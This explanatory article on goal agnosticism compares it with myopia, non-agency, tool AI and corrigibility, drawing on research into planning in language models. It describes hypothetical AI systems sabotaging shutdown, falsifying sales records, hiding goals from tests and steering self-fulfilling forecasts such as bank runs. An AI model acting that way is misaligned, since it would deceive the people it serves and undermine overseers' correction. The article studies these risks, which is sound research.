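# How goal agnosticism relates to myopia, non-agency, tool AI and corrigibility

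## What is goal agnosticism, and what are the four properties it is compared with?

Goal agnosticism is a proposed safety property of AI systems. A system is goal agnostic if it has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its input, and if it almost never behaves like a dangerous optimiser when nobody has steered it. The name comes from a researcher who writes online as porby, whose *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023) gives the fullest definition.

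Goal agnosticism responds to an old worry that a powerful system pursuing a goal in the world will pursue it as people specified it, even if they meant something else, and may resist when they try to fix the mistake. A goal-agnostic system would have no such goal of its own. In porby's view, people could then gradually get more capability from it and correct errors as they went, instead of having to give a strong optimiser the right values at the first attempt.

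Goal agnosticism is easy to confuse with four other properties that might offer similar benefits: myopia, non-agency, tool status and corrigibility. These properties concern different things, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary from machine learning and decision theory.

### Predictors, conditioning and simulacra

Porby mainly has in mind predictors, which are models that output a probability distribution over what comes next or, in some designs, over whether a statement is true. Large language models are the familiar example. Developers feed such a model the opening of a document, cut into short pieces called tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the actual next token had probability p, the penalty, or loss, is −log p, which is near zero when the model was confident in the right token and large when it was confident in a wrong one.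 Training adjusts the model over an enormous number of such steps to reduce the loss.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why predicting text takes a broad range of skills. A model that correctly continues a worked solution to 347 × 28 needs some ability to multiply, and one that continues chess games needs the rules of chess. Continuing a story well takes more, because it depends on what the characters believe and hope for. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants.

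Software produces text by picking a token from the model's distribution, adding it to the input and running the model again. Everything in the input narrows what is likely to come next. This narrowing is called conditioning, and people do it with a prompt, special tokens or further training. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems* (2023), porby imagines a model that has learned separate numerical markers for niceness and correctness. A user who asks for niceness of 0.9 and correctness of 0.05 might get a cheerful tutor who falsely explains that dolphins have thumbs and cannot swim.

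That tutor is a simulacrum, a character or process that a predictor produces under some condition. David and the helpful assistant that chatbot users talk to are also simulacra. A simulacrum may have goals that the predictor lacks. For example, David wants the job, but the same model can just as well write a version in which Linda gets it. Marks and colleagues therefore think it is sensible to talk about David's beliefs and goals, but fraught to talk about the language model that way.

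### Utility functions and instrumental behaviour

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers. The agent picks the action a with the largest expected utility, Σ P(s | a) U(s), where U is the utility function and P(s | a) is the probability that a results in state s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. AI theorists call such an agent VNM-coherent, after von Neumann and Morgenstern.

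An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A does not meet the conditions. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap until it had its original item back and less money. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* makes the general point that any agent departing from the theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation.

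The theorem doesn't specify what the outcomes are. They may be states of the world, such as money in a bank or pieces on a board, or they may be the agent's own outputs. Goal agnosticism depends on this second possibility. In *One path to coherence* (2023), porby describes an idealised predictor whose utility function covers only its outputs, given its inputs. One can write the function as U(x, y), where x is the input and y is the predicted distribution. Its value is high when y is the well-calibrated prediction for x, and it has no term for anything that happens afterwards. Such a predictor is fully coherent. It can predict a text in which somebody makes a fortune or loses one, and neither the gain nor the loss affects its utility.

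Instrumental behaviour is action taken because it helps to achieve something else. Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, quoted in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. The standard example is staying switched on. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that an AI cannot achieve its goals after it is shut down, so it has an incentive to ignore, avoid or sabotage shutdown requests.

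Goal agnosticism aims to remove the incentive for intermediate steps, since these need a final goal to serve. porby gives the example of concealment. A system that plots against its developers benefits from making its internal workings hard to read, but a goal-agnostic model does not, so researchers who inspect its internals would not have to overcome deliberate concealment. The argument assumes that nobody trains the model directly on what those inspections find.

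### The two clauses of the definition

The *FAQ* sets two conditions for goal agnosticism. The first, called the preference clause here, is that the system cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about external world states, and is best described as a VNM-coherent agent whose utility function gives positive value only to the conditional mapping from input to output. The second, the rarity clause, is that a random sample of the system's behaviour has a negligible probability of being a dangerously capable optimising process with incorrigible preferences about the outside world.

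A preference is "unconditional" here if it holds whatever the input. A language model halfway through the record of a strong chess game favours strong moves, but the same model given the start of a jambalaya recipe does not, so that preference is conditional. A preference can be unconditional even when others outweigh it. In porby's example, someone dislikes bread (−1), likes cheese (100) and loves garlic (1,000). Offered garlic bread or cheese, this person takes the garlic bread, at 999 against 100. The dislike of bread is outweighed but still present, so it counts as unconditional.

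The clause also distinguishes a system that predicts from one that wants to predict. A system that wants good predictions to be made has a goal about the world, and in an extreme case it might seize resources to make more of them, which a system that only maps inputs to calibrated outputs would have no reason to do. The two could look identical in ordinary use, but instrumental behaviour such as seizing resources would distinguish them.

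In the rarity clause, a "random sample" is one whose conditions nobody has chosen. A sample that tells a story about a person deciding what to have for lunch is no cause for concern, but one that amounts to a working simulation of a genius bent on destroying the world is past porby's threshold. According to a footnote, "negligible" means something like the chance of guessing a block of text from its SHA-256 hash, not something like 0.1%. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit fingerprint designed to give no usable clue to the text. There are 2^256 (roughly 10^77) possible fingerprints, so a blind guess has about one chance in 10^77 of matching.

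Goal agnosticism comes in degrees. A system either meets the preference clause or does not, but porby allows that a near miss may be almost as useful. For example, a predictor that learned from all of humanity might keep whatever goals every human shares. It would not strictly be goal-agnostic, but porby would not see that as much of a problem. The rarity clause is itself a matter of degree, because "negligible" is not a single number. An earlier post, *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* (2023), describes a spectrum from an agent whose utility is concentrated on a tiny target in a vast space of states and actions to a system whose utility function directly specifies the right output for every input.

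"Goal-agnostic" can be misread as describing an optimiser that has no built-in goal and can be given any goal by a user. Even porby thinks the term isn't a good one, partly because a goal-agnostic system can play chess to win.

### InertBot, DevilBot and the switch

A toy example in the *FAQ* shows why the definition needs the rarity clause. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to output whatever sequences lead to the worst possible outcomes. The example combines them into one system with a switch, which runs InertBot when it points left and DevilBot when it points right.

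The assembly has no preferences at all when the switch is to the left, so it has no unconditional preferences about the world and meets the preference clause. But the rarity clause excludes it, because setting the switch by coin toss would produce DevilBot half the time, which is far from negligible.

In porby's picture, a large language model is more like a switch with 10^500 positions, one for each possible context, and only one of them is DevilBot. To reach that position, the model would have to output the exact sequence DevilBot itself would produce, not just text about DevilBot, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. Reaching a perfectly benevolent AngelBot by accident is about as unlikely, so the rarity of DevilBot does not make good behaviour likely. The figure of 10^500 is an illustration, and porby offers no method for measuring the real one.

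The rarity clause covers only prompts drawn at random, but people choose prompts deliberately. Suppose a prompt has Alice complaining that her professor called her laser gun unsuitable for the science fair. Even a model with no training as an assistant will probably continue with more about the laser gun, rather than with a string of symbols or the news that Alice's friend Bob is a prairie dog. A few lines of context narrow an astronomical number of possible continuations to the sensible ones. This makes such models useful, but it also means that someone who looks for a setting can reach it even if random draws would almost never produce it.

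Goal agnosticism is a claim about a system's defaults, and porby says it does not make the system safe. If someone turns the switch to DevilBot, DevilBot will probably not let them turn it back. A system could also satisfy both clauses and be extremely fragile and dangerous to use, though porby sees no reason why anybody would build one.

### Why redescription is not enough

The preference clause faces an objection from decision theory: with a little ingenuity, one can make any agent's preferences look conditional. Grace (2021), setting out an argument of Shah's, observes that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. A creature that lies twitching on the ground maximises the function that returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does. In general, let h be the history so far and a the next action, and define:

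U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Every agent, including DevilBot, maximises its own version of this function, which assigns value only to the agent's action. If the existence of such a function were enough to make an agent goal-agnostic, DevilBot would be goal-agnostic, and so would every other agent.

In reply, porby says that an agent is goal agnostic when no description that attributes unconditional preferences about the world to it fits its behaviour. Finding one description that leaves out the world is not enough to show this. DevilBot fails the test because "makes things as bad as possible" describes it well. If a broad language model passes, it is because no statement of what it favours in the world fits its behaviour across chess games, recipes and family quarrels.

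A footnote adds that the conditional utility function should be among the simplest ways to describe the system. This requirement matters because a system's outputs are part of the world, so even an ideal predictor could be described as having some contorted preference about world states. Only a standard of simplicity rules out such descriptions, and the *FAQ* does not supply a formal one. DevilBot and an ideal predictor are clear cases even without a formal standard, but two careful people could disagree about a model somewhere in between.

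### A thermostat and four levels

Whether something is goal-agnostic also depends on where one draws its boundary. When a commenter asked about thermostats, porby answered that they are goal-agnostic, though in an uninteresting way, since a thermostat holds a room at whatever temperature someone sets. But if the boundary includes a dial fixed at 72 degrees, the thermostat is no longer goal-agnostic, because it then favours one state of the room over the others.

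The engineers who designed the thermostat wanted a device that worked, but the thermostat does not have that goal itself. Once installed, it is part of a larger system that includes a furnace, a family that turns the dial, and perhaps a timer. If the timer resets the dial to 72 every morning, the whole system has a standing preference, even though the thermostat still has none.

Language models have the same four levels:

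- The training process alters a model until its predictions improve. One can describe it as having a preference about something outside itself, the model, so porby does not count it as goal-agnostic.
- The model is the trained network, a mapping from inputs to outputs. Claims that a predictor is goal-agnostic belong here.
- A simulacrum is what the model produces under a given condition. A simulated chess player prefers winning positions and is not goal-agnostic.
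- The deployed system is the model together with the software, tools, memory and people around it. An outer loop around an ideal predictor makes another agent, as porby points out in *One path to coherence*, while the predictor inside stays perfectly goal-agnostic.

A property at one level need not hold at the next. A training process with a preference can produce a model that has none, and that model can produce a simulacrum that has many. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *The Scientist AI*, which comes from a separate research programme at the organisation LawZero. They write that a model of the distribution of human text is not goal-directed relative to its training corpus, but that deployment software, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) can easily make it goal-directed.

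### Why broad prediction might produce the property

porby argues that real predictors can be expected to be goal-agnostic, but the argument is not settled. It can be illustrated with a model trained on games by a chess player and by a player of antichess, a variant in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. If the wish to lose pieces leaks into ordinary chess, the model predicts badly and training weakens the leak, so each preference ends up tied to its own game. If the training data also includes other games, all levels of skill, human writing of every kind, computer programs and laboratory data, hardly any preference about the world could survive in all of them at once. The argument depends on this breadth, because a model that learned to predict only one person would share that person's preferences. porby concedes that small experiments cannot prove the argument for future models, though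 they could count heavily against it.

Chatbots add a complication because developers train them further after the predictive stage. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to flip a coin. The user will ask an easy probability question about dice, one of the model's preferred tasks, if the coin lands heads, and will request a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text ends during the user's turn, just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 variants, whereas the base model, which had only predictive training, typically stayed near 50%.

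A fair coin's outcome doesn't depend on which task anyone prefers, so a calibrated predictor should also stay near 50%. The further training evidently moved the model away from pure prediction, but it didn't necessarily give the model an unconditional preference about the world. The assistant character's traits may instead leak into text that the character isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues consider both this explanation and the possibility that the model itself has taken on the preferences. They also found that the later Claude Opus 4.6, when asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, continued the request as though it were a line in a data file, much as a base model would. Anthropic's summary of the work leaves open whether the later training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

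### The four other properties

A myopic system places no value on anything after the current step or episode. *Corrigibility Transformation* sets the limit at one time step ahead. Some writers instead use "myopia" to mean not thinking about the future at all, or choosing outputs without regard to their effects.

Non-agency means that a system does not choose actions to bring about outcomes it prefers. Authors differ on the exact test. Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's affordances (the actions open to it), goal-directedness and intelligence.

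A tool AI is defined by its role, which is to give information or do a bounded task for a person who decides what to do with the result. The closest concepts in older writing are the oracle and the genie. As the blog Astral Codex Ten describes them, an oracle answers a question and waits for the next, while a genie carries out an order and waits for another.

A corrigible system accepts correction, including being changed or shut down. Formal work divides this into five requirements. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview on the subject, defines corrigibility more broadly to include reporting possible problems unprompted and keeping humans in charge.

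## Is a goal-agnostic system myopic, and is a myopic system goal-agnostic?

Myopia and goal agnosticism appeal to safety researchers for much the same reason. A system that does not value the future has little to gain from acquiring power for later use, or from behaving well in training so that it can misbehave afterwards. But "myopia" covers several properties. Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, rewards only one of them. None of these properties guarantees goal agnosticism, which requires at most one of them.

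### Three kinds of myopia

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "myopic". A cognitively myopic system does not consider the future. A value-myopic system may consider the future but places no value on it, so a value-myopic predictor values only the accuracy of its next prediction. A consequence-blind system chooses its outputs without regard to any of their effects.

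A weather forecaster illustrates the difference. No competent forecaster is cognitively myopic, because forecasting Friday's rain requires thinking about Friday. A forecaster would be value-myopic if she cared only about today's forecast and would not spend ten minutes on notes that would improve tomorrow's. She would be consequence-blind if she gave the same forecast whether or not it would keep people away from the beach.

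Pretraining does not reward cognitive myopia. The loss at each step covers only the next token, but the right next token often depends on what comes later. To predict a strong player's next chess move, a model has to work out how the opponent could reply. janus therefore expects language models to reason about the future because doing so helps them predict the next token.

It is harder to see why pretraining does not reward value myopia either, since a loss on the next token looks as short-sighted as a loss can be. The explanation lies in the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. A transformer runs the same computation at every position in a text, and a mechanism called attention lets later positions read the intermediate results of earlier ones. When training corrects a bad prediction at position 50, it also adjusts the computation at position 10 that position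 50 drew on. Let ℓ_j be the loss at position j, and let θ_i be the model's parameters as it uses them at position i. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the total training signal, or gradient, as a double sum:

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the current position, while the terms with j > i reward computation at position i that helps only with later predictions. According to janus, models will therefore trade some accuracy on the next token for greater accuracy over the whole text. For example, after reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model already retrieves the tower's location, which doesn't help it predict the likely next word, "is".

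Pretraining does reward one kind of myopia, consequence-blindness. The training text already exists, so no prediction can change it. If the model puts a high probability on the wrong token, training penalises the error and then supplies the true token before the next prediction. The model therefore gains nothing by predicting a token that would make the rest of the text easier to predict. This argument weakens when the training text includes the output of language models, because a model's predictions may then be correlated with the text it is learning to predict. janus thinks the effect is unclear, both in theory and in practice.

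### Oesterheld's toy model

Preparing for later predictions is easy to confuse with steering towards easier ones. In a comment on janus's post, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld separated the two with a small model. Each training example is a triplet (x, z1, z2). The model has to predict z1 from x, and then z2 from x and z1. It has three components:

- f is a shared component that turns the input into an internal representation, y = f(x).
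- g1 is an output component, or head, that predicts z1 from y.
- g2 is a head that predicts z2 from y and the true value of z1.

Sharing f saves effort because both predictions require some interpretation of x. Training adjusts f and g1 to reduce the loss on z1, and f and g2 to reduce the loss on z2. The loss on z2 therefore never changes g1, but both losses change f.

Now let x be a position in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it). Let z1 be the number at that position and z2 the number after it. Suppose that g1 is large enough to compute z1, but g2 is too small to compute z2 unaided. For x = 10, the right answers are 55 and 89. The head g1 could output 55.0000000000034, with the ninth number, 34, hidden in the decimal places. Then g2 would only have to add 55 and 34.

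Training does not produce this trick. The head g2 receives the true value, 55, so the hidden number never reaches it. Even if g2 did receive g1's output, only the loss on z1 changes g1, and the extra decimals increase that loss.

Steering fails for a similar reason. Suppose that z1 is 0 in 60% of the training examples, and that z2 is always 0 when z1 is 0 but is hard to predict when z1 is 1. The training examples are fixed, so g1 can't make the easy case more common by predicting it. Overstating the chance that z1 = 0 therefore brings no gain on z2 to offset the higher loss on z1. If g1 gives z1 = 0 probability q, its average loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). With natural logarithms, this is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is about 0.67, and rises to 0.98 at q = 0.9.

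The shared component f, by contrast, has to divide its capacity between the two predictions if it is small or if y can hold only a little information. It may then sacrifice accuracy on z1 for accuracy on z2, and when z1 is easy it will use most of its capacity for z2. So f is not value-myopic, but it is still consequence-blind, because g1's output never reaches g2 during training. Oesterheld notes that this blindness depends on the set-up. If g2 learned from g1's outputs instead of the true values, training could push f to make g1 produce outputs that help predict z2.

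Neither f nor g1 has to be cognitively myopic. If predicting z1 requires working out z2 first, training g1 on z1 also trains it to work out z2.

The AI researcher David Krueger asked whether a model with unlimited capacity would still sacrifice accuracy on the next token to predict later ones better. Oesterheld thought it would not, because the sacrifice comes from two predictions sharing the same limited computation. If so, the sacrifice is not evidence that the model prefers later accuracy to present accuracy.

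### How much real models prepare

While at the AI company Conjecture, janus and colleagues ran an informal test of value myopia. They blocked the gradient through the attention connections, which removes the terms with j > i from the double sum. Later positions could still use earlier results, but training no longer adjusted those results to be useful later. The team trained four ordinary and four blocked transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data and tuned the training settings for each design. Blocking reduced performance very little at 117 million parameters, but the reduction grew with scale. janus published no figures and warned readers not to treat the experiments as strong evidence.

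Wu and colleagues later published a similar comparison with quantitative results. They began with an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number x and usually has only to repeat it, but with probability p it must instead add up the values of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. An ordinary two-layer model learned to compute each sine when its number arrived and store it for later. A blocked model had to compute all ten sines at once and did badly. With p = 0.3, its scaled loss was 1.03, compared with 0.003 for the ordinary model. A model that always answered zero would have scored 1.26.

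The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. With a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design, the loss was 3.28 for the ordinary model and 3.40 for the blocked one. A model that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so blocking left most of the benefit of context intact. Wu and colleagues call the likely explanation "breadcrumbs", meaning that the information that helps with the present token often happens to help with later tokens too. They contrast this with "pre-caching", in which a model computes something useful only later.

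They also estimated how much accuracy the ordinary model loses on the next token. They trained a second model that could use all its computation for the next token while reading the first model's stored results, and its loss was 3.26. The sacrifice that janus described was therefore only about 0.02 at this model size. In a further test on Pythia, a family of open language models, the gap between ordinary and blocked training widened as size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which matches the trend in the Conjecture experiments.

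Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for blocked models and 2.53 for ordinary ones. Blocking did little harm to the models' handling of simple syntax. They also studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to a concept, in Google's Gemma 2. They switched off one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features that mattered mainly for later tokens contributed less to forecasts of upcoming words than features with an immediate use. Researchers can thus often read future words from a model's internal state even when the model has computed nothing specifically for those words.

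Oesterheld's conflict over a shared component also has a counterpart in real models. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that predicts the next token in one stream of computation and stores information for later in another. This design lowered the loss by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion, but much of the gain also appeared in a control model that had the extra computation without the separation. The new design beat this control by about 0.02 at every size. The two jobs therefore seem to compete, but these results do not show that the competition gets worse as models grow.

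### Planning for a later word

A model may also select a later word and then choose the words before it to fit. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this planning only if there is causal evidence that the same internal representation leads the model to produce both the later word (forward planning) and a context that suits it (backward planning).

Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" follows it. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably produced "an" where it was needed, and the smallest always chose "a". Models that had succeeded did worse when the researchers switched off the features for "accountant", and models that had failed did better when the researchers amplified those features. In a similar test, some smaller models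 could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". The larger model's success is a clear case of looking ahead only to get the next word right.

A language model can prepare for words further ahead when it writes rhyming verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, a line of verse ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. That line ended with "a starving rabbit". Altering these features at the line break changed the final word, while altering them elsewhere had no effect. The team found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

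Evidence from other models is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme that the larger Qwen-3 models produced, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of both forward and backward planning across 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how well a model's internal states predicted the next eight tokens of its written reasoning. Accuracy fell for more distant tokens, and longer foresight appeared only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern.

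Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that when researchers can decode information about possible futures from a model, the model may have worked out the consequences of those futures. It may instead have encoded general facts about its environment, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the answer. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise asks for evidence that a model uses the information, as well as that the information is present.

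Even clear evidence of planning, such as a planned rhyme found inside the model, would not show that a model steers the text to make its own later predictions easier. People who write couplets often have a rhyme in mind before they start the line, so an accurate predictor of couplets has to infer that rhyme. A model that steered would, more often than human poets, choose rhymes that made its later predictions easier. Comparing the model's choices with those of poets could therefore distinguish steering from accurate prediction.

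Claude 3.5 Haiku is also more than a pure predictor, because Anthropic trained it further to be an assistant. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining puts only weak pressure on models to plan, because it supplies the correct next token even when a model has failed to plan for it. Reinforcement learning in which a model continues from its own outputs may add pressure, because the model's earlier mistakes then stay in the text it has to continue.

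### Instrumentality

porby has a separate word for the property that matters most to goal agnosticism. "Instrumentality" is a system's learned tendency to take intermediate steps that serve a goal. Consider an agent that receives a reward only at the end of a game with thousands of moves. Almost everything it learns to do is a means to that reward. A pretrained predictor is near the other end of the scale, because training scores each output at once. As porby puts it in *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, such a system's values are satisfied as soon as it produces the right output, and it doesn't need to change anything in its environment first.

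Instrumentality in this sense concerns outputs, so it can be low in a system that reasons far ahead. porby accepts that language models represent later tokens and share computation with later predictions, but neither fact means that they choose outputs for later gain.

Changes to training can raise instrumentality even if the model still produces text. Suppose developers have a model write a long passage, let an automated critic grade it, and reward the early tokens for the grades that later tokens receive. The early tokens then become partly a means of earning good grades later. In a more fanciful case, a model has to explore a physical world, trick gatekeepers and fight monsters before it may submit a prediction. It may learn to take such actions in order to make predictions, perhaps even outside training. The argument for consequence-blindness in pretraining therefore does not apply to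 reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a model's outputs affect what happens next and its reward depends on the result.

A single output is not a sharp boundary either, because each run of the network consists of internal steps, some of which produce results that later ones use. In 2023, porby thought the step from input to next token was too short for worrying plans to develop inside it, but that training a model to predict more and more at once might eventually produce them.

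janus warns that a model trained on a myopic objective may not itself be myopic. One fear is that an optimiser with its own goal could form inside a predictor, predict well throughout training, and then pursue that goal in unfamiliar situations. porby considers this possible but unnatural, because every step towards such an optimiser would have to improve predictions, and the training data constrain the model in an enormous number of ways. porby expects low-instrumentality models to fail mostly by producing nonsense, rather than by competently pursuing a wrong goal, and has called for experiments to test this.

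### Does goal agnosticism require myopia?

An ideal goal-agnostic predictor does not have to be cognitively myopic. Suppose someone asks it to continue an engineering report on a dam that should last until 2150. A calibrated continuation may require detailed reasoning about silt, rainfall and concrete over more than a century, even though the predictor's utility function has no term for whether the dam stands.

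The predictor does not have to be value-myopic either, at least in janus's sense. A transformer that gives up accuracy at position 10 to gain accuracy at position 50 places value on more than its next prediction. But the trade involves only accuracy on a given text, not any state of the outside world, so it does not violate the preference clause.

Consequence-blindness comes closest to being a requirement for goal agnosticism. If the utility function has no term for anything that happens after the output, an output's effects cannot count in its favour. Self-fulfilling predictions complicate this, because their accuracy depends on their effects.

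The requirement applies to the model and not to its simulacra. A simulated chess player still chooses moves for their consequences on the board.

### Does myopia guarantee goal agnosticism?

Consider a system that maximises the sales a shop records by midnight tonight. It places no value on anything later, so it is value-myopic over an episode of one day. But it fails the preference clause because it prefers more recorded sales whatever anyone types into it, which is an unconditional preference about the world. If it is capable enough to be dangerous and resists correction, it also fails the rarity clause, because it optimises constantly.

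The system's deadline does not prevent instrumental behaviour. At 11 p.m. it has a reason to resist being switched off, since it would lose an hour of sales. It also has a reason to sell goods that the shop does not have, or to enter false sales in the database, because the refunds and complaints will not arrive until tomorrow, when they no longer matter to it. The deadline does remove any reason to spend the evening building influence that would be useful next year. A deadline one second away would leave even less time for scheming, but the system would still have a preference about the shop's records.

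Cognitive myopia does not guarantee goal agnosticism either. A thermostat with its dial fixed at 72 degrees does not consider the future, and it is harmless because it can do so little, but it is not goal-agnostic.

Other designs ignore only some consequences. janus mentions lonely causal decision theory, under which an agent assumes that its actions don't affect any other decision, including its own future ones. If the midnight system followed this theory, it would have no reason to persuade customers, because it would assume that it couldn't influence their choices. It could still add false entries to the database directly.

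Even a fully consequence-blind system may not be goal-agnostic. janus points out that consequence-blindness does not constrain behaviour, because a model can pursue as an end in itself whatever another system would pursue as a means. For example, a network that learned only from the recorded decisions of one ruthless executive might copy a drive to control rival companies without calculating the effects of any decision. porby's argument for goal agnosticism depends on broad training data, which this network would lack.

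## Can a myopic system still steer the world?

The system that maximised a shop's sales had a goal in the world from the start. A system scored only on its predictions can also gain an incentive to change the world if making a prediction helps it come true.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a trusted AI system announces each morning the probability that a bank will fail that day. If the figure is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.1. If it is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. The system can therefore announce either 0.1 or 0.95 and be perfectly calibrated.

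Its developers score each announcement against what happens to the bank, using log loss. With natural logarithms, the expected losses are:

- for announcing 0.1: −0.1 log 0.1 − 0.9 log 0.9 ≈ 0.325
- for announcing 0.95: −0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 ≈ 0.199

The loss is lower for 0.95, so training on these scores pushes the system towards causing a bank run. The whole benefit arrives on the day of the announcement, so the incentive applies even to a system that gives no weight to anything after that day. Scoring by squared error doesn't remove the incentive, because the expected error is still lower for 0.95 (0.0475 versus 0.09).

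The incentive favours predictable outcomes, whether good or bad. Any self-consistent announcement p has an expected log loss of −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If the bank had only a 1% chance of failing while depositors stayed calm, announcing 0.01 would have an expected loss of 0.056, and the system would do better by keeping them calm.

The same incentive can make a forecast false. Suppose that at another bank the chance of failure rises with the announced figure q and equals 0.2 + 0.5q. The only self-consistent announcement is 0.4, with an expected loss of 0.673. But announcing 0.18 reassures depositors enough to cut the chance of failure to 0.29. This makes the outcome easier to predict and lowers the expected loss to 0.638, even though the forecast understates the risk. Log loss rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

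A predictor that learned to exploit this would be value-myopic but not goal-agnostic. It would favour the outcome that was easier to forecast, whichever bank people asked about, and that is an unconditional preference about the world.

### What past records leave undecided

A predictor that learns only from fixed records has no such incentive, because its predictions cannot change those records. (Consequence-invariant training, part of LawZero's design, aims to keep such incentives out.) But the records do not determine what the predictor should announce about a bank whose depositors will read the announcement. Either 0.1 or 0.95 would be calibrated if announced, and past data may not favour either.

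porby calls such cases reflective predictions, because the predictor has to predict something that its own predictions influence. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* excludes harmful choices between equally valid answers from the ideal predictor by assumption, but does not assume that real predictors will be so well behaved. Where a predictor supplies its own ground truth, it can choose among the self-consistent answers at no expected cost in accuracy. If the way it happens to choose serves some goal, every reflective question gives it an opportunity to pursue that goal. The loop need not be as tight as a model predicting its own next output. Even a slight causal link between the prediction and a person it influences may be enough.

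porby has no complete answer and proposes several lines of research. One is to generate a vast number of reflective training examples, perhaps trillions, that always settle on a simple and harmless answer. For the bank, they could teach the predictor to announce 0.1. Whether the habit would carry over to unfamiliar cases is an open question. Another idea relies on the limited computation in a single run of a network. Finding a self-consistent answer can take many rounds of refinement, which a network with a fixed number of steps may be unable to complete, though porby doubts that this limit would rule out every worrying plan. Developers could also confine predictors to subjects such as mathematical proof, where they never need to model another predictor. That would sacrifice a lot of usefulness, because reflection turns up in so many ordinary questions.

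One proposed test for steering is to cut known texts in half, let the model write its own second halves, and score both versions with a range of reward functions. If the model's endings consistently score higher than the real ones on some measure, such as predictability, the model may be steering. Nobody can try every possible reward function, and a model that was already hiding its aims might pass, but predictability is an obvious measure to start with.

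### Two repairs and their costs

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a "counterfactual oracle". A random device occasionally hides the system's answer from everyone, and the system receives a score only when this happens, so the scored answers cannot influence anybody. If depositors stay calm when they hear no forecast, the best answer for the first bank is 0.1.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Sometimes people need that prediction. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a collision alarm, whose predictions become false when drivers heed them. A driver wants to know what will happen without the alarm, but a regulator deciding whether to publish a forecast needs to know what publishing it would do. The method also requires people to withhold some answers,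 which could be harmful if a withheld answer was a warning.

Developers could also change the scoring rule by adding a fixed penalty c whenever the bank fails, whatever the system announced. In ordinary forecasting, this would not change the best answer, because the announcement would not affect whether the bank fails. At the first bank, the expected losses become 0.325 + 0.1c for announcing 0.1 and 0.199 + 0.95c for announcing 0.95, so the system does better with the calm outcome once c exceeds about 0.149.

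This repair works by giving the system a reason to prefer that banks survive, which defeats the purpose of a goal-agnostic predictor. It would also make the forecast for the second bank less honest, since the system could reduce the penalty by understating the risk even further.

### The button problem

In the bank example, the system's own output brings the reward. A myopic agent may also act for the long run because its choice is correlated with choices at other times. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with an agent that can press a button for +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. The agent cares only about the current episode, so it seems certain to press.

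Pressing is the behaviour safety researchers want here. Refraining resembles the deception they fear, in which a model gives up something during training for a later gain.

Now suppose the agent believes that its predecessor, running the same program, reasoned as it does. If the agent presses, its predecessor presumably pressed too, so the agent's total for the episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor presumably refrained too, so the agent's total is 0. The agent therefore refrains, even though it doesn't care about its successor. Acting on the expectation that similar reasoners will choose alike is called superrationality.

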